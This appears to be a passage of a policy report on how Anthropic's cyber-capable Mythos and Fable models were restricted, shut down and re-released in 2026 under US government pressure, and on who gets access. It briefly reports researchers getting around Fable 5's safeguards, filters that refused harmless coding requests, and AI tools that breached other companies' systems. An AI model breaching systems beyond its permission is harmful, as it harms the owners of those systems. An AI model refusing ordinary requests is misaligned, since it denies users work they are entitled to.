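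The full benefit cannot be measured because most partners do not publish what they fix. Some partners reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026), but that figure does not show how many were fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can check only the open-source part of the project, since a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco can repair its own products without disclosing the fixes.

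The open-source results are less encouraging. Anthropic scans these projects itself and reports flaws to their maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. On 2 November the dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) showed:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models had found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 5,087 |
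| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or less than 2% of all the possible flaws. The security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger, about 4% of those reported (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted an earlier disagreement in September, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202. The dashboard may be more accurate, since it is meant to include fixes that maintainers released without an announcement, but outsiders cannot check its total against the ledger.

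Both percentages probably understate the share of flaws that maintainers will eventually fix, because more than half of the reports entered the ledger after early September and maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some maintainers also could not keep up with the reports and had asked Anthropic in the spring to slow down. By October the company had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

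Anthropic had also begun sending many reports to maintainers unchecked, leaving them to work out which flaws were real and serious. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and maintainers 51.3%. Many of the unfixed flaws may therefore matter less than the totals suggest, which weakens both the case for the project's benefits and the fear of what attackers could do with its findings.

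A fix protects an organisation only once it is installed. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch gives attackers a "roadmap to the bug" while other machines remain unrepaired. An organisation that updates within days gains from a partner's fix, but one that takes months, or runs a version its maker no longer supports, may be in more danger than before the fix came out.

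Some software will not get fixes from the project. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers flaws that the company finds in open-source software and in closed software it has permission to test. If a local contractor wrote the Jakarta bank's payment system fifteen years ago, no partner has a reason to examine it, and Anthropic may never learn that it exists. The same is true of many tax, customs and land-registry systems that governments commissioned.

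How much a country benefits from Anthropic's project depends partly on the software it uses, as well as on its wealth. Anthropic's list of disclosed flaws includes a serious one in DHIS2, an open-source health information system that many African and Asian health ministries use. Since October, open-source projects anywhere have been able to ask Anthropic for free scans. A ministry that runs common open-source software can therefore benefit considerably without joining the project, while a richer one that paid for a secret custom system gets no benefit for that system.

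Owners of custom software have to check it themselves. One analyst at Booz Allen, an American government contractor with access to Mythos Preview, reviewed eight working systems in twelve days. The company said this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. Owners can also repair what they find without waiting for a volunteer. In the first three weeks of a separate Anthropic security product, companies used the publicly sold Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said this was faster than its open-source work largely because the companies were repairing their own code. The bank in Jakarta could have started the same way, but it would have had more false alarms to sort through than a Glasswing partner and no help from Anthropic in writing the fixes.

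## The US government overrides the company, June 2026

In early June 2026, Anthropic needed no licence to give a foreign bank or agency access to its models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told the company that it needed one before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers, including Americans. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June. By then Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards and promised the government early access to future models.

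### A voluntary order

President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that seemed to rule out this kind of intervention. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could choose those partners with the government. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered, so outsiders would know no more about the government's threshold than about Anthropic's. The order also told CISA, the cyber agency that had no access to Mythos in April, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such models where appropriate.

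Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order never defines a trusted partner or limits how long the partners' head start can last. A developer and the government could in principle indefinitely restrict a model to partners they choose. The order doesn't specify whether a foreign organisation can be a partner.

The order states that nothing in its section on AI models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It created no new licensing power, but it left every department's existing legal powers in place, including the Commerce Department's export controls.

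### From a nationality rule to a worldwide shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and had automated filters that blocked requests resembling hacking, including many harmless ones. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

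The Commerce Department's "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that it required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model or giving a foreign national access to it, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The letter warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter did not explain what had created that risk.

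The ban covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, except permanent residents. A company can usually tell roughly where a request comes from, but not whether a user in Chicago is an American or a Canadian whom the letter barred. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the requirement took effect immediately. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the department gave the company 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that it was disabling both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

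Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose, since it made the order as visible as possible. But Anthropic plainly could not have checked the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users in an evening. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A future order of this kind might therefore cut off only foreigners.

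The letter also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein warned that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Some organisations still had the older model, Mythos Preview, at the end of the weekend because the letter named only the two June releases. Constantin reports that the American firms Dragos and Cisco kept it, which let them continue searching their software, while ENISA, the EU agency that coordinates cyber defence for 27 allied and friendly countries, was cut off. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, lost access to the new models while evaluating them.

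### What prompted the letter

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of it. Anthropic and the government disagree about how serious the finding was.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a senior official who told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

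Anthropic said the finding was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, attackers could still get elsewhere whatever the withdrawal of Fable 5 denied them. The restriction would have failed the foreign-competition test that the United States adopted for satellite images in 2020.

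Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a great deal of revenue at stake, but its account has some outside support. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to Lutnick that the company's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a *New York Times* report that some of the officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), still defended the decision in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he told a House committee that it rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". The government has not published that evaluation. On the public evidence, Anthropic is probably right about the severity of the finding, but that doesn't mean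 it responded reasonably when officials called.

### Reactions among allies

The loudest warnings came from France, where most of the likely presidential candidates condemned the shutdown. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, compared AI to electricity, which others can cut off if they control the supply. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, France's leading AI company, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of a digital colony of the United States.

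The European Commission was more careful. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that security measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had proposed a package of laws on chips, cloud computing and AI on 3 June, nine days before the letter. Only about 10% of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty requirement under the proposal, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

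In Britain, the former armed forces minister Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called the country's own AI capability the central question for its defence. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed British policy for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

The letter made no exception for Asian allies either. Japan and South Korea's access was not protected by their membership in Pax Silica, a US-led alliance meant to secure the supply of chips and keep its members' AI industries tied to America's. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the decision "baffling" because the same administration had loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China.

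The government was also inconsistent about dependence on AI. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum told US security agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable an AI system their people relied on. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* observes that a week later the government made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments relied on.

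### Trusted partners at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. Rose, Rinke and Payne (2026) reported in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* that the leaders discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. In the June executive order, the partners were organisations chosen by a developer and the US government, whereas at Evian the term raised the question of which countries would qualify. Wider access would let G7 members build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

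Five days after the US government overruled him, Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended a closed lunch with Trump and other heads of government, where they discussed how countries should share access to products like Anthropic's. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the lunch to call for a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding.

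The G7 leaders ended the summit by promising to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that Europe and the United States use each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both gain if European firms can safely use the best models (B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026)). This argument for access is stronger than an appeal to friendship, because a break-in at a European bank could cost American banks money too. But the G7 has no formal powers, and the leaders didn't announce a list of partners, any criteria or a date.

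### Whether the order was aimed at allies

Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, rejects the idea that the United States used a "kill switch" against Europe. According to published accounts, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, which would have affected Americans as much as anyone else. When the company refused, officials needed a legal tool that worked immediately, and Christakis could find only one that qualified.

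He goes through the alternatives. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct production but is not designed for product recalls. No agency can recall AI software the way regulators recall a medicine. The government could use export controls immediately, but they apply only to foreigners, so the letter had to be about foreigners. The encryption rules of the 1990s had the same limit.

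Christakis also criticises the letter because its nationality test kept out a French engineer defending a hospital network but did nothing about an American criminal. He objects to the secrecy, the short deadline and the failure to warn allies. He finds the European anger somewhat ironic, since Europeans themselves have championed restricting models when their safeguards may have failed.

His explanation of the 12 June letter is convincing, because a government that wanted to disadvantage Europe would hardly have started by asking for a withdrawal that covered its own companies. But his explanation is less consistent with how access returned, because once officials had time to decide who should get Mythos 5 back, they started with American institutions.

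### The legal basis

The letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

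The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter barred foreigners of every nationality. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreigner regardless of country or purpose. Spies can lie about who they are, as the suspected Chinese state hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had done. A defender of the letter could cite this risk, but it would justify strict checks on users everywhere rather than a ban on foreigners, because a spy can also pretend to be American.

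Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* similarly distinguishes the directive from the Commerce Department's earlier "is informed" letters on chips, which concerned specific Chinese buyers. Using such a letter to control an entire product worldwide was new. It also departed sharply from the administration's decision a year earlier to scrap the AI Diffusion Rule as too burdensome.

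The second provision covers new technology better but may require the department to follow a set procedure. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same capability and who would decide when access could return. Kessler later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary for an "is informed" letter. This leaves open whether the department can use such a letter to avoid the procedure for emerging technology.

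A harder question is whether using a hosted model is an export at all. When a Canadian in Chicago types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer, the rule on deemed exports applies only if Anthropic has "released" technology or source code to her. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it has not, since she never sees the model's weights, design or code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Use by someone in Lyon is also hard to call an export, because the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. In June, the bureau's website still carried its old advisory opinions placing cloud services outside its authority.

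The department might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the chance of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with a model one.

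Rozenshtein's other theory, that the model's answers are controlled technology, would avoid the dispute over release, because Anthropic does release an answer to the person who asked for it. But the letter put the licence requirement on the two models, not on any category of answer. It also didn't name any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. Most answers from Fable 5 had nothing to do with hacking, so a control on dangerous answers would not justify a ban on using the model to draft a letter.

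The Remote Access Security Act, the House bill on foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, also counts against the department. Mayer Brown reads it as evidence that Congress thinks the bureau currently has no power over such use. That evidence is not decisive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and one chamber's vote does not change the law.

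The department's authority was therefore strongest over the foreign employees who could handle the weights, though the letter affected them least, and it was doubtful over ordinary users. Mayer Brown suggests that next time BIS could follow a more orderly process by identifying the technical features that make a model dangerous and publishing them in a holding category for newly controlled items. Other developers could then tell in advance whether a model would need a licence.

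### The lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court, although it was already suing the government over the Pentagon dispute. But one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its software team includes Canadians working in Canada. It said that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to the company, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the court to set the directive aside and said it would seek an order blocking enforcement in the meantime.

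MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded the export control statute. That statute limits court review of BIS decisions, so Legion would probably have to show that the department had no power to issue the letter, which is harder than showing that it used its power badly.

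In its complaint, Legion also argues on free-expression grounds that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA bars the president from restricting. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this arguable, but notes that the export regulations contain no such limit. Their only partial counterpart is an exception for software that is already widely available, which might cover a model that anyone could use. Legion's argument would be much stronger if the government relied on sanctions law instead.

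A claim under the First Amendment itself would draw on cases like *Bernstein*, in which the plaintiff wanted to publish his own program. But Legion wants to keep using someone else's service, and the company that made the model stayed out of the case.

The department lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for and may leave the court nothing to decide. No ruling or dismissal was public by early December. The government had similarly relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing in *Bernstein*. In both cases officials kept a legal theory on which no court had issued a final ruling. Kessler has made clear that he regards this one as usable, telling Congress in July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the June order.

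### How access came back

Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", organisations that the Commerce Department had approved and listed in an annex. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Mythos 5 returned first, while Fable 5, which had more safeguards, remained unavailable. This order makes sense if officials trusted their list of users more than Anthropic's filters.

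The letter also stopped using people's nationality to decide who could use Mythos 5. The approved institutions' foreign employees could use it, and so could Anthropic's own foreign staff, as Reddie notes. But every institution on the first list was American, so an Indian engineer at a listed bank could now use the model while a British official at the AI Security Institute could not. The list came nine days after the leaders at Evian had talked about trusted partners.

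On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models. The letter to Anthropic said a licence was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of either one, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the method Amazon's researchers had reported, but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said the Commerce Department's testers had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

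Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, provide staff to help test them, report serious failures of its safeguards quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. These promises went further than the voluntary framework in the June order, which officials were still designing. The company asked that such rules be written into law and applied equally to all leading developers.

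Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only to the American organisations on the June list. Anthropic could now legally restore foreign Glasswing members' access to Mythos 5, but said it was still coordinating with the government on when to do so.

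## Company and White House share control, July to December 2026

As of December 2026, Anthropic decides most applications for its restricted models itself and reviews the most sensitive ones with the US government. White House officials have asked developers to limit the launch of a new model and to withhold other models from an ally's testers. They have mostly relied on requests, which a company can legally refuse. But refusing became riskier in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models within hours of a disagreement.

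### A launch limited by request

Anthropic's two models were still offline when two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported the request on 25 June and called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

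OpenAI confirmed the arrangement the next day. It said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", but that accepting it was the best way to reach wider access, according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) by the risk analysis firm RANE. RANE thought such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

The request caused much less disruption than the letter to Anthropic, because nobody had started to rely on GPT-5.6. Officials also approved whole organisations, so they did not need the letter's test of individual users' nationality. But the effect on a foreign company waiting for the model was similar, and there was no licence it could ask OpenAI to apply for.

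Governments could not secure access to American models by cooperating with Washington on other things. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain alliance. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported days later that the European Commission still had no access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber instead. The Commerce Department had just lifted its controls on Anthropic but kept the power to withdraw access. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't", which would benefit Cohere.

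### The partner list

In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a CNBC report that officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter. The partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval. Constantin linked the change to Gold Eagle, an effort to coordinate fixes for software flaws.

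The White House replied that participation was voluntary and denied that it approved AI releases. Both accounts could be true, because a developer might join a scheme voluntarily and then have to clear its partners with officials, and approving a model's first users is different from approving its release. The denial left open whether an official can remove an organisation from the list, which is the question that matters most to an organisation left off it.

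Anthropic's own statements support part of the CNBC report. On 21 August the company wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it was expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". This is good evidence that officials helped choose the members. The claim that they could veto a member still rests mainly on CNBC's two unnamed sources.

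Companies were keen to get on the government's list of "trusted partners", which are offered models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but also reported confusion about the list outside the administration. An organisation that wants early access to an AI model may not know whether to lobby the developer or the White House, and each can refer it to the other. In 1998, by contrast, a foreign bank could look up whether its country qualified for strong American encryption.

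### The unpublished framework

In early August officials showed AI companies the voluntary testing framework that the June executive order had called for. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta would review a draft at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The subject had become more urgent because Anthropic and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their tools had breached other companies' computer systems.

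The framework tests whether a model can uncover software flaws or support sophisticated cyberattacks, according to Channel Insider's *White House Meets OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic on AI Cyber Tests* (2026). Its text is not public, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that only the participating companies, which also include Microsoft and Nvidia, can see the details. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that members of Congress attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

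In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and asks which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders cannot answer the last question from a published rule, so a foreign government seeking early access cannot tell whether the developer is free to agree. The criteria for choosing trusted partners are equally unclear.

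Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could learn from detailed tests of hacking ability, and a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to do badly on them. But officials could publish the rules on partners and foreign governments without revealing any test, much as the AI Diffusion Rule listed its favoured countries.

### The British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute gives the clearest evidence of how far the White House's influence extends. Britain set it up in 2023, and leading developers have let it test models before release. Because this testing is voluntary, the institute had no legal right to early access when the access stopped.

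Britain had already asked Washington in June for an exemption from the letter that cut off Anthropic's foreign users. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one.

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute its new model, Mythos 5.1, to test before release. Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. The announcement did not mention any request about British testers. IT Pro could not confirm the company's reason (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). British officials told the Financial Times they were worried about a "wider protectionist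 shift" among American technology companies.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House was involved. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, sets out what each party said:

- **The White House** did not reply to either Politico or Bloomberg officially. But a senior administration official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before developers shared new models with partners. The official justified this "because they're American companies" and said it had been the policy for every new frontier model.
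- **Anthropic** declined to comment to Politico, which reported that the company appeared to have complied so far.
- **OpenAI** declined to comment to Bloomberg.
- **Britain** confirmed the report through an unnamed official. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

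The official's reason would be a good reason to delay a wide release, since defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. It is a weaker reason to delay giving the model to a small team of testers at an allied government's institute. Sharing it with them adds some risk of a leak, but they might find a failure in its safeguards that the American testers missed. The institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its June launch, so the claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with earlier practice, unless American officials had finished their own tests first.

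Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had expected Britain to lose this kind of access. He thinks the US government treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that foreign institutes that depend on early access to American models can look as if they are trying to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "unserious", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

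Access came back sooner than that argument suggested. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, described a softer attitude to international work on AI safety. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain, which was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation.

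These reports concerned only Britain, so they do not show whether a developer can give a new model to testers in Japan or the EU without asking Washington first.

As with the satellite companies, the government got what it wanted without issuing an order, so there was no legal finding, no end date, and no decision that Britain could challenge in court. The public learned of both the request and its reversal from newspapers. For about three weeks, British officials could reasonably have blamed Anthropic for a policy that the White House wanted. Anthropic has not explained its decision, so it is still unknown whether the company would have withheld Mythos 5.1 without the request.

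The request worked because two American companies had the models Britain most wanted to test, and both needed the US government's goodwill. It would have failed if either company had been willing to risk a dispute with the government, and it could not have stopped the institute from testing Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

### What Anthropic still decides

While the White House gained influence over early access, Anthropic found ways to offer Mythos more widely. In its August announcement, Anthropic argued that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a list of suggested repairs has much less opportunity to do so. Anthropic therefore let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security, and began working with security companies that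 wanted to run the model inside their own tools.

On 6 October it opened direct access to many more organisations. Under the scheme in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), approved users get Mythos as well as versions of the public models with fewer blocks. They apply for one of three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page describes:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
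|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, studying malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

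An individual applicant must show a passport or other government ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, describe its security work and declare that it has certain protections, such as multi-factor login. For Red Team Access, it must also carry out background checks and prove its expertise. An established testing firm can prove its expertise with a recognised accreditation. A smaller one can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services, and a recent test report or client reference. A new firm in Nairobi could plausibly meet that standard after a year.

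Anthropic also monitors what approved users do. It normally requires them to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Anthropic bans large-scale data destruction, extortion and election interference at every level.

The programme's public pages do not list eligible countries. Applicants need a paid account, so the programme is closed to places where Anthropic does not sell its services. Elsewhere, the company uses its judgement. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, it considers an organisation's legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel access. These are close to the reasons Anthropic gave in 2025 for refusing Chinese-owned companies. A firm in India or Indonesia cannot look up how Anthropic rates its country's laws.

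The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. This makes sense for a programme meant for cyber defence, but many governments place their cyber defenders in or close to intelligence agencies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Such an agency might face more questions than a private bank, even if it only wanted to protect hospitals.

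This would be a clear improvement for the Jakarta bank that had no application form in June. It could apply online for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The bank would not need to show that an attack on its code could affect 100 million people. If Anthropic refused, the bank could apply again after seven days with better evidence. It would still have no independent body to appeal to, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

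Indonesia's central bank would face a harder choice if it wanted to test the country's payment system with a realistic attack. It might need Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every organisation "in depth in collaboration with the US government". To apply, it would have to explain what it could not do with the level of access below. Anthropic does not say how much of an application American officials see, so the central bank might be telling a foreign government where it suspects its own defences are weak.

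Project Glasswing's members are moving to this top level and do not need new approval for current models. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, "both in the US and internationally". This suggests that a foreign organisation needs agreement from both the US government and Anthropic, at least for the top level.

### Other restricted releases

American public agencies got another route to Mythos on 30 November. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) announced that approved security teams could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate. GovCloud is the first region where customers can use Mythos on work covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the American export rules for weapons. A civilian agency such as CISA, which had no access to Mythos in April, can now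 apply to use it there through the same verification programme as everyone else.

OpenAI continues to vet security professionals through Trusted Access for Cyber, the scheme it introduced in February. Liu, a blogger enrolled in that scheme, describes Anthropic's as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic has also started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which extends the same method of control from hacking to biology.

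Google has also limited access to at least one leading model. When Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October, only selected users had access to it. The limit alone does not show that officials asked for it, because developers also stagger releases for commercial and technical reasons.

### Export controls as a threat

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government is due to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January 2027.

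These commitments affect access only indirectly. An auditor might check whether a company follows its own rules for vetting users, but that would not give a refused applicant a way to appeal. Incident reports could affect access more. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Officials intervened in June after one report about Fable 5's safeguards. If every developer reported regularly, officials would have more occasions to ask a developer to withdraw a model.

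Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair of the task force and manages its relationship with AI companies. In an interview published on 19 October, The Information asked him whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He said they were, and cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreigners' use of technology. Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, reports that Michael also mentioned enforcement by the Justice Department. Michael said Anthropic had refused to pull back a model with broken safeguards and was under export controls within two hours.

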